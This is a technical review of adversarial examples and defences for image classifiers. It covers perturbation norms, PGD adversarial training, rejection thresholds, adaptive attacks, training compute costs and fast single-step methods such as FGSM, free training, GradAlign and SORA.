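# Adversarial training and rejection thresholds set from adversarial examples: what they cost and how they depend on the attack

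## Adversarial examples, norm constraints and the two kinds of defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, where an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph so little that a person would hardly notice, but the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. There are two broad kinds of defence. In adversarial training, the defender generates adversarial examples while the classifier is learning and trains it to label them correctly. In rejection, the system scores each input and refuses to classify those that look suspicious. Both often rely on attacks that the defender has generated in advance, which takes computation and builds in assumptions about what the attacker will do.

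Ordinary classifiers have almost no resistance to adversarial examples. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The network labelled 95.1% of unmodified test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 57.9% when an attack could shift every colour value by up to 1/255, one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and to zero when the limit was 8/255.

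### What the attacker may do

The original input is x, its correct label is y, and the perturbation, the change the attacker adds, is δ. The model sees x + δ. The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The definition does not require a small perturbation, so even an unaltered photo of an apple in a mesh bag can count. Researchers still use the small-perturbation definition because it makes labelling easy. If δ is too small to turn a truck into anything else, y is still the right label for x + δ, and nobody has to check the picture. Goodfellow calls attack and defence under this constraint a toy game and warns that real attackers will not keep to it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019)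 accepts this but still considers the game useful, because a model that fails at it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any error or one particular wrong label. Knowledge ranges from nothing about the model to all of its weights (white-box access). Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, on the cryptographic principle that security should not depend on keeping a design secret. Most papers define the attacker's capabilities by a norm and a budget.

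### Four ways to measure a perturbation

A norm turns a perturbation into a single number for its size. The Lp norms share one formula:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The L1 norm (p = 1) is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm (p = 2) is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. As p approaches infinity, the largest change dominates, so L∞ is the size of the largest single change. L0 is the number of values changed. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count the same. For colour images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts altered pixels, each of which holds three colour values, rather than individual values.

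Take a patch of four grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and let δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2).

| Norm | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | three values differ from zero | 3 |
| L1 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 | 0.5 |
| L2 | √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = √0.09 | 0.3 |
| L∞ | largest of 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0.2 |

This perturbation is within a budget of 0.25 under L∞ but exceeds it under L2, so a budget must be stated with its norm. Which of two perturbations is larger also depends on the norm. Putting the whole change into one pixel, δ = (0.3, 0, 0, 0), leaves the L2 size at 0.3 but lowers the L1 size to 0.3 and raises the L∞ size to 0.3.

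L2 and L∞ can disagree sharply on real images. Goodfellow compared images from MNIST, a standard set of small grey handwritten digits. A 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel was still a 4, but the noise had an L2 size of 4.8, while the closest 4 and 9 in the comparison were only 2.83 apart. An L2 budget that allows the noise therefore also allows some digits to become other digits. In L∞, the noise had a size of 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, so a budget can allow the noise without allowing one digit to become another. Goodfellow therefore preferred L∞ to L2 for such images, but noted that the best choice depends heavily on the application.

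### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form. With θ for the network's weights and L for the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, the objective is:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

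In the inner problem, the maximum, the attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss on one input. In the outer problem, the defender chooses weights that minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the data (E stands for that average). In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, the defender runs an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss in small steps while staying within the budget. The defender then updates the weights in the ordinary way, using the attacked images in place of the originals.

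By Danskin's theorem, this update lowers the worst-case loss, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights, provided the loss function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neural networks meet neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

If the worst-case loss on an input is low enough, no perturbation in the allowed set can fool the network on that input. This guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside the set, and PGD only approximates the worst case, so a better search might still find a damaging perturbation within the set. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean images. In Hou and Liu's experiments, training at 8/255 lowered it from 95.1% to 84.1%, while raising accuracy under attack at that budget from zero to 43.1%.

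A figure like that 43.1% is usually called robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Robust error is the remaining share, which includes inputs the model misclassified even without an attack. Because nobody can try every attack, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

### Rejection and its two kinds of mistake

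A rejection defence adds a detector, a rule or model that scores how likely each input is to be adversarial. If the score passes a threshold, the system rejects the input instead of classifying it. Many detectors use low classifier confidence as a sign that an input is adversarial. For example, *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that rejects an input when its highest class score does not exceed a threshold.

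Such a system can err by rejecting a clean input (a false rejection) or by accepting an adversarial example and giving it the wrong label (a missed attack). A stricter threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false rejections, and no threshold eliminates both unless the scores of clean and adversarial inputs do not overlap. The acceptable rate of false rejections is a matter of judgement. Sotgiu and colleagues set their threshold to reject 10% of clean inputs. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) allowed at most 1% of correctly classified clean inputs to be rejected, and considered a significantly higher share unacceptable.

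A detector may have to reject many clean inputs to catch most attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested detectors that learn from adversarial examples and found that catching 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 meant rejecting 40% of clean images. (The detectors' designers had made no claims about that dataset.) If 100 of every 10,000 inputs were attacks, the system would stop 70 of them and reject 3,960 legitimate images. A single accuracy figure hides this trade-off, so Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting both the detection rate and the false rejection rate, or at least the share of attacks caught when the false rejection rate is 1%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the two rates against each other for every threshold.

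Rejection also allows robust error to be defined in more than one way. Stutz and colleagues take the inputs for which some allowed perturbation passes the threshold, and report the fraction of them for which one passes with a wrong label. If an attacker can get 800 of 1,000 test images past the threshold, 200 of them with a wrong label, robust error is 25%. Sotgiu and colleagues count every rejected attack as a success for the defence and divide by all the images, which gives 20% for the same system. Figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

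### When the real attack is not the expected one

An attack can depart from the one the defender used in its algorithm, its budget or its norm.

A different attack algorithm searches the same set of allowed perturbations in a different way. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. The drop is modest because the training attack was fairly strong. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that a model will not resist stronger attacks if the attack used in training fails to find adversarial examples reliably. Detectors have the same weakness. One MNIST detector caught 96% of the attacks from two older algorithms, with under 1% false rejections, but caught 75% when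 Carlini and Wagner switched to a stronger algorithm.

A larger budget enlarges the set of allowed perturbations. Hou and Liu's network trained at 4/255 kept 65.5% accuracy at that budget and 36.6% at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 reached only 43.1% there, so training at the smaller budget accounts for 6.5 points of the 28.9-point fall. The rest reflects the greater difficulty of resisting larger perturbations. On MNIST, error can rise much more sharply beyond the training budget. Stutz and colleagues trained a classifier with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and let it reject low-confidence inputs. Its robust error was 1.7% at 0.3 and 100% at 0.4.

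A different norm changes the shape of the set, so it includes perturbations the defender never considered, even at a budget that sounds moderate. The same MNIST classifier had a robust error of 81.5% under L2 attacks with a budget of 3. That budget is large, slightly above the distance of 2.83 between Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9, so the change of norm may not explain all of the error. The general problem is well established, though. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as holding up in tests but not transferring across threat models.

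If a better attack algorithm succeeds within the stated norm and budget, the defender's claim was false. But as Carlini and colleagues point out, an attack under another norm does not break a defence if the defender never claimed it would withstand such an attack. The attack may still show that the defence has little practical use.

### Why the test has to fit the defence

Goodfellow observes that if the attacker has to commit first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. When a system is deployed, however, the defender has committed first, and the attacker can study the system. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, including its rejection rule. Carlini and colleagues see very little value in an evaluation that doesn't include one.

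Defences that reject inputs need to be tested with attacks that take rejection into account. A standard attack pushes an input towards any wrong answer and may well leave it where the system refuses to classify, which makes the defence look good. Sotgiu and colleagues therefore wrote an attack that lowers the score of the true class and raises the best score among the other real classes. Rejection does not count as one of those classes, so the attack pushes inputs towards confident wrong labels. A detector in Carlini and Wagner's study flagged 98.5% of MNIST attacks by an attacker unaware of it, but stopped none by an attacker who took it into account, and the average L2 perturbation had to grow only from 2.05 to 2.26.

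An adaptive attack can still be too weak to test a defence properly. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had come with adaptive tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They found no single attack that would have worked on all thirteen, and concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, by Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), supports this conclusion. It studies a defence that gives every class a dummy twin, trains the network to assign adversarial examples to the twin, and then maps the twin back to the correct class. AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks, lowers only the true class's score, so images are classified as the twin and the system still answers correctly. On CIFAR-10, the defence's robust accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack, but 29.52% when Yu and colleagues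 lowered the scores of the true class and its twin together.

A failed attack can also reflect gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the network's gradients give the search no useful direction. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a defence does not increase robustness if it only makes finding an adversarial example take ten seconds instead of one.

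### The choices that tie a defence to an attack

Adversarial training depends on the attack's norm and budget, which define the set of perturbations over which training maximises the loss, and on the attack's algorithm, which determines how thoroughly it searches that set. Rejection also depends on the data used to set the threshold. If a defender picks the threshold that best separates clean images from the output of one attack, that threshold depends on the attack's norm, budget and algorithm. Stutz and colleagues avoided this by setting their threshold from clean images alone, but their scores still depended on an attack because the classifier had learned when to give low confidence from L∞ perturbations with a fixed maximum size.

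## What it costs to generate adversarial examples during training

Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training mainly because the defender attacks the network before every weight update. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues made standard for this purpose, computes a new gradient at every step. Most of the extra time therefore depends on the number of steps, K.

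### One training step with PGD

PGD gets its name because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. For each batch of training images, the procedure is:

1. The defender draws a random δ from the allowed set. Under the L∞ norm, this means drawing each value of δ uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. The network classifies x + δ, and backpropagation computes g = ∇δ L(θ, x + δ, y), the rate at which the loss changes with each input value.
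3. δ moves by a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If δ has left the allowed set, the algorithm projects it back to the nearest point inside. It also keeps x + δ within the valid range of pixel values.
5. The algorithm goes through steps 2 to 4 K times in all, with the weights θ fixed.
6. The network classifies the final x + δ, backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the defender updates the weights as in ordinary training.

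The norm determines the form of the step and the projection:

L∞: δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)

L2: δ ← Π(δ + α · g/‖g‖₂), where Π(v) = v · min(1, ε/‖v‖₂)

A small change v in the perturbation changes the loss by about g · v, the sum of the products of the corresponding values of g and v. Both formulas choose v to make this sum as large as possible. If no value of v may exceed α in size, every value should move by the full α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If instead the Euclidean length of v may not exceed α, v should point along g, which puts most of the change where the gradient is largest in size.

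For a patch of four grey pixels with g = (2, −1, 0, 2), which has length 3, an L∞ step with α = 0.1 adds (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1), and an L2 step with α = 0.3 adds (0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.2). The projections also differ. If the L∞ budget is 0.25 and a step has brought δ to (0.3, 0, −0.05, 0.1), clipping reduces the first value to 0.25 and leaves the others unchanged. An L2 projection shrinks all values in proportion, so with a budget of 0.4 it reduces every value of a perturbation of length 0.5 to 80% of its size.

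Mądry and colleagues trained with L∞ attacks only. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Seven steps can move a colour value by 14/255, almost the full width of the allowed range. They ran the search only once each time an image came up, because the image would get a new random start the next time.

A single run of the attack is enough only if different starting points lead to similar losses. To check this, Mądry and colleagues attacked a handful of images from 100,000 random starts each. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, even though the perturbations were far apart. The loss also levelled off after a small number of steps. These results support using a short search in training, but they can't rule out a rare, much more damaging perturbation that following gradients doesn't find.

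### Counting the passes

Ordinary training needs one forward pass per image to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient for the weights. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu et al., 2019) explains that each PGD step also needs a forward and a backward pass through the entire network, which takes a similar amount of computation. Training with K PGD steps therefore needs K + 1 forward-backward passes per image, including the one for the weight update.

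| K | Where researchers use it | Passes per image | Passes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ordinary training on CIFAR-10 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 7 | Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 recipe | 8 | 400,000 |
| 10 | common CIFAR-10 setting today | 11 | 550,000 |
| 40 | Mądry and colleagues' MNIST recipe | 41 | 2,460,000 |

An epoch is one pass through the training set, which has 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 60,000 for MNIST. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, put the slowdown at a factor of K rather than K + 1, which makes little difference when K is large. Defending against several norms at once can further multiply the computation needed to search for adversarial examples.

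### Why the search is hard to avoid

A processor can attack all the images in a batch in parallel, but it has to run the K steps for each image in order. Johnson and Rim (2026) point out in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that each step needs the perturbation from the previous step. Batches must also be processed in order, because the attack on each batch needs the weights as updated on the previous batch. More hardware can make each pass faster, but with K = 10, every weight update still takes eleven passes in sequence.

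Generating the adversarial examples once and reusing them in every epoch would also save work, but each example is specific to the weights it was computed for, and those weights change with every update. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, seven-step PGD cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 87.3% to 50.0% when it used the network's own gradients, but only to 64.2% with gradients from a separately trained copy and to 86.0% with gradients from a copy trained only on clean images. Examples made before training starts would resemble those from the clean-trained copy, so they would barely reduce the accuracy of a network that has since learned some resistance.

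Training on adversarial examples made for other networks doesn't give much protection. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker with access to the trained network's weights can still reliably find new ones. Danskin's theorem doesn't justify reusing stored examples either, because it requires the worst perturbation for the current weights, and a stored perturbation generally isn't the worst one.

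The remaining option is a weaker attack with fewer steps. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with a single-step attack at large perturbation budgets had no resistance to PGD. The single-step attack produced such a narrow set of perturbations that the networks could learn to resist those alone. Later single-step methods try to prevent this failure.

The loss is smaller with two or three steps. Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images the same size as those in CIFAR-10. Under a 20-step attack, the network had 17.1% accuracy after two-step training and 22.8% after seven-step training. Seven-step training took two and a half times as long and lowered accuracy on clean images from 67.9% to 59.9%.

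On MNIST, Johnson and Rim compared adversarial training using three attack steps with training using forty. They set the L2 budget at 7.5% of each image's L2 norm, or roughly 0.7 for a typical digit. Under attacks with that budget, accuracy was 96.2% after three-step training and 96.6% after forty-step training. When they doubled the attacker's budget, the gap grew to 3.5 points, with accuracies of 72.5% and 76.0%.

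The number of steps needed also depends on the perturbation budget ε. When ε is small, the loss is often nearly linear across the allowed set, and Mądry and colleagues observed that a single step then finds examples close to those PGD finds. As ε grows, the loss becomes less linear and the direction of the first gradient becomes less reliable, so a shortcut that works at a small ε may fail at a larger one.

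### Larger networks, more data and more runs

Adversarial training also needs larger networks, which adds computation beyond the attack itself. The boundary between two classes has to bend around the whole allowed set of every image rather than just separate the images. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST with networks of increasing size. Small networks that could learn to classify clean digits assigned every image to the same class under PGD training. For CIFAR-10, they made a residual network's layers ten times wider. The arithmetic in a convolutional layer grows with the number of input channels times the number of output channels, so most layers needed roughly a hundred times as much. The factor of K + 1 then multiplies the larger network's computation.

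Adding training images also increases computation, since each one needs K + 1 passes per epoch instead of one. Data augmentation, which shows the network altered versions of existing images, adds variety with less computation. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an important tool against robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on unseen images falls as training continues.

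Robust overfitting can make a large part of a training run useless. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD. Its accuracy on attacked test images jumped at epoch 100, when the learning rate (which scales the weight updates) first dropped, then fell over the following epochs. A better optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), the new optimiser Muon reached 40–44% union accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attacks in every norm considered) within 10 to 15 epochs, when the standard optimiser was still at 25–35%. Muon still led to overfitting late in training, and the paper advises keeping the version of the network that does best under attack on held-out images.

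This check takes computation too. Suppose a defender holds out 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and attacks them with 20-step PGD after every epoch. Each check takes 100,000 passes, about a fifth of the 495,000 that one epoch of ten-step training takes on the other 45,000 images. A thorough final test takes more computation. The strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST used 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, or 2,000 passes per image. Testing 10,000 images this way takes 20 million passes, the same number as eight epochs of their training.

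The defender also has to choose K, α and ε, and trying a different value usually means another full training run. The right values vary between datasets. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) used ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For two of its defences on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it used five steps of 1/255 with a budget of 4/255.

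### Measured training times

Measured slowdowns are often smaller than K + 1. In *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019), Xiao and Zheng trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti. Ordinary training took 56 minutes and adversarial training took 460, about eight times as long. The table compares this with other measurements.

| Source | Data | K | Ordinary | Adversarial | Measured ratio | K + 1 |
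|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Zheng | CIFAR-10 | probably 7 | 56 min | 460 min | 8.2 | 8 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 780 min | 5,418 min | 6.9 | 8 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 2 | 811 min | 2,053 min | 2.5 | 3 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 7 | 811 min | 5,157 min | 6.4 | 8 |
| Asante and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.25 min | 18.73 min | 5.8 | 11 |
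| Asante and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 64.68 min | 230.21 min | 3.6 | 11 |
| Johnson and Rim | MNIST | 40 | 5.4 s per epoch | 110.5 s per epoch | 20.5 | 41 |

Xiao and Zheng don't state how many steps they used, but seven is most likely. They ran the competing defences with the original code, and Mądry and colleagues used seven steps. Training with seven steps would take 8 × 56 = 448 minutes, close to the 460 that Xiao and Zheng measured, although ten somewhat faster steps would also fit.

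An attack step often takes less time than an ordinary training step. Johnson and Rim timed six values of K between 1 and 40 and found that an epoch took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds. One attack step over the training set therefore took about half as long as an ordinary epoch, which accounts for the 5.4 seconds. The two CIFAR-100 runs by Shafahi and colleagues both imply 621 minutes per step, or 77% of an ordinary run. In the Tiny-ImageNet runs, the share was about a quarter. An attack step doesn't have to load new images, update the weights or compute gradients for them, which probably explains much of the difference. K + 1 is a good count of passes but tends to overestimate the slowdown in hours, especially where ordinary training spends much of its time on work that attack steps skip.

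For the same reason, cutting the number of steps reduces training time by a smaller percentage. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls ten steps the usual research default and reports that such training took 3.10 hours on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. A variant with smaller perturbations and only three to five steps took 2.14 hours, which is 31% less time for at least 45% fewer passes.

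In a small-scale example on current hardware, Jung and Szyller trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with ten-step PGD. Training took an average of 1 hour 22 minutes on one GH200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. At eleven passes per image, that is 82.5 million passes, or about a million a minute. If Xiao and Zheng used seven steps, their card ran about 70,000 passes a minute, so the newer system was about 14 times as fast.

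Training times have fallen because of better training methods as well as better hardware. By 2020, Wong and colleagues had cut seven-step training on CIFAR-10 to 69 minutes by using a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, and the network had 50.7% accuracy under a 50-step attack with ten restarts. But very short runs can make the network less robust. Asante and colleagues' 19-minute CIFAR-10 run produced a network with 36.1% accuracy under a 50-step attack, while Jung and Szyller's longer run reached 49.4% under a somewhat weaker 20-step attack.

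Computation is therefore no longer a serious obstacle to adversarial training for a single network of this size, but the slowdown still matters to anyone who needs many runs. In Jung and Szyller's timings, the closest thing to ordinary training is a defence that adds random noise to the images instead of attacking them. It took 8 minutes for 90 epochs with larger batches. At that rate, 150 epochs would take about 13 minutes, a sixth of the time for adversarial training. Testing four budgets with three random seeds each would take under 3 hours with noise and 16.5 hours with PGD. These figures are for a ResNet-18 and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and training time grows quickly with network and image size.

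## Cheaper ways to generate training attacks and how they fail

The search for damaging perturbations takes K of the K + 1 passes in adversarial training, so most attempts to reduce training compute aim to shorten the search. Some methods take fewer steps, and some use one gradient for two purposes. Others avoid input gradients or attack only part of each batch. Nearly all keep the defender's norm and budget but search the allowed perturbations less thoroughly.

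### A single step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full L∞ budget:

δ = ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y))

If the loss were linear across the allowed set, this would be the worst perturbation in it. Training with it takes two passes per image, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD.

Single-step adversarial training can fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 20, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The network still classified the single-step training examples correctly, so the failure did not appear in the training loss. The network had overfit to the attack, whereas in robust overfitting it overfits to the training images.

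Pan then saved the weights more often and found that the collapse took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Over 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse to the shape of the loss. FGSM only tries perturbations of one size, so the network can lower its loss at that distance and leave it high closer to the original image. They attacked an FGSM-trained network with single steps of different lengths, and its accuracy was 38.2% for a step of 3/255, 91.3% for 5/255 and 58.1% for 9/255. PGD reduced accuracy to 0.2% or less at all three budgets. A long step can jump over the region of high loss, whereas PGD's small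 steps can stop inside it. After the collapse, the training examples do little harm and the network is effectively training on clean images, which would explain the rise in clean accuracy.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the failure with backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger instead of the image's content. Here the trigger would be the FGSM perturbation.

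Catastrophic overfitting is a form of gradient masking, and a short PGD test can miss it. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse. A defender who uses single-step training therefore needs to test with a longer attack, and often enough to catch a collapse that takes less than an epoch.

### Random starts

Wong and colleagues added a random start to FGSM in 2020. The attack first changes each colour value by a random amount between −ε and ε. It then computes the gradient at the new point, takes a step of 10/255 and clips the total change to the budget of 8/255. Training still needs two passes per image.

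The random start makes the perturbations smaller on average and more varied. Suppose the gradient for a colour value is positive. The change to that value starts at a random point between −8/255 and 8/255, then increases by 10/255, up to a limit of 8/255. It reaches the limit 62.5% of the time and otherwise ends between 2/255 and 8/255, so the average change is 6.9/255.

A later method, N-FGSM, draws noise from twice the range and doesn't clip the result to the budget, yet it is usually more stable, so smaller perturbations can't be the whole explanation. Teymourian and colleagues conclude that variety in perturbation size matters, because the network then can't adapt to a single size.

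The random start doesn't reliably prevent collapse. In CIFAR-10 tests, training with it gave 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18 with its layers in a different order. On a standard ResNet-18, the average was 14.2% with a standard deviation of 20.0 points, consistent with one successful run and two collapsed runs. Accuracy was zero on a wide residual network, and on CIFAR-100 it was zero for three of the four networks.

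Whether a cheaper method works also depends on the size of the perturbation budget. MultiGrad, which changes only those colour values whose gradients agree in sign across several random starts, gave 66.5% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 but zero at 16/255. Success at one budget is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work at a larger one.

Reported results also depend on which version of the network the researchers keep. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods using the same networks and a 100-epoch schedule. Plain FGSM reached 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with zero in Teymourian and colleagues' experiments. Pan and Yao kept the version with the best PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, which probably dates from before the collapse. Keeping an early version gives a usable network but wastes the rest of the run, about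 80 epochs if the collapse comes at epoch 20.

In the same benchmark, random-start FGSM took 1,902 seconds and reached 43.1%. PGD training took 7,027 seconds and reached 50.5% with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights from successive updates. Without averaging, PGD reached 44.3%. Since Pan and Yao applied averaging to the fast methods, PGD with averaging is the fairer comparison.

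Some improved single-step methods come close to PGD. LIET, which removes label information from the attack's starting point, reached 50.0% in 2,605 seconds, or 37% of PGD's time. NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, reached 50.1% in 2,937 seconds. But on CIFAR-100, NuAT fell to 14.4%, while LIET reached 26.6% and PGD 26.9%.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

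In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a remedy that directly encourages the condition under which one step is enough. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

Ω = 1 − cos(∇x L(x), ∇x L(x + η))

Here η is random noise within the budget. The penalty is zero if the loss is linear near the image, because the two gradients then point the same way, and it rises if the loss curves and the gradients differ. Training minimises L + λΩ, where L is the loss on random-start FGSM examples and λ is usually 0.2.

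In Pan and Yao's benchmark, GradAlign raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.1% to 48.0% and cut the standard deviation between runs from 5.3 points to 0.6. But training took 5,612 seconds, about three times as long as with random-start FGSM and 80% as long as with PGD. Teymourian and colleagues count three forward and two backward passes, which understates the computation because the penalty contains gradients, and the defender has to differentiate through them to update the weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes, training took 35,944 seconds with GradAlign and 28,573 with PGD.

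GradAlign can also fail outright. Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of λ from 0.2 to 1.0 on PathMNIST, a set of small colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and accuracy under PGD never exceeded 8.7%.

### Returning to averaged weights

Pan proposes letting the weights drift and then restoring them from a running average, in which each new set of weights counts for 0.05%. The weights from a 75-batch collapse therefore make up less than 4% of the average when the collapse ends. The defender replaces the current weights with the average if accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best value.

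Pan's measurements suggest why ordinary training can't make this correction. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. Gradient descent follows the training loss, so almost nothing pushes the weights back toward the average.

Pan combined the reset with a training method that penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs with it did, and these averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. A run took 1.05 hours, about half as long as PGD training.

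The evidence for the reset is limited. It was triggered in only one of those four runs, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The result is also sensitive to when the reset happens. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, but a threshold of ten delayed the reset by an epoch and accuracy ended at 7.9%. The method also fails with plain FGSM training, because the average then drifts along with the weights.

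### One gradient for two updates

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes advantage of the fact that one backward pass can give the gradient for both the weights and the input. The method trains on each batch m times in a row:

1. The network classifies x + δ, and one backward pass computes both gradients.
2. The defender updates the weights with one gradient and moves δ one step with the other.
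3. After m repetitions, the final δ becomes the starting perturbation for the next batch.

Each epoch takes m passes per image, so the defender trains for fewer epochs. Teymourian and colleagues used m = 8 for 10 epochs, or 80 passes per image. Ten-step PGD would reach that number in just over seven epochs.

This shortcut makes the attack less accurate. Each step of δ uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update, and the starting perturbation comes from different images. The network also trains on the same batch eight times in a row, so it gets less varied data for the same number of updates.

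In Teymourian and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, free training didn't collapse on any of the four networks, but it produced less robust models than PGD training. On the CIFAR-10 PreActResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.2%, against 46.2% for ten-step PGD. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on Tiny-ImageNet, free training scored 13.5%, against 18.8% for N-FGSM, which took about the same time.

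### SORA's adaptive step size

SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues published in 2026, varies the step size and shortens it when the loss starts to bend. It works as follows:

1. Each colour value starts at a random point within the budget, and the network computes the input gradient g there.
2. Each value moves in the direction of its gradient's sign by a random amount between 0 and α*.
3. The network classifies the result. The backward pass that updates the weights also gives a new input gradient, g′.
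4. The method compares g′ with g and sets α* for the next batch.

The ratio r = sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁ compares how fast the loss rises along the step direction after the step and before it. If the loss is linear, g′ equals g and r is 1. For g = (2, −1, 0, 2) and g′ = (1, −0.5, 0, 1), the ratio is 2.5/5 = 0.5, so the loss is rising half as fast after the step as before it. If the loss has constant curvature along the step, it peaks at a distance of α/(1 − r) from the starting point, where α is the length of the step already taken.

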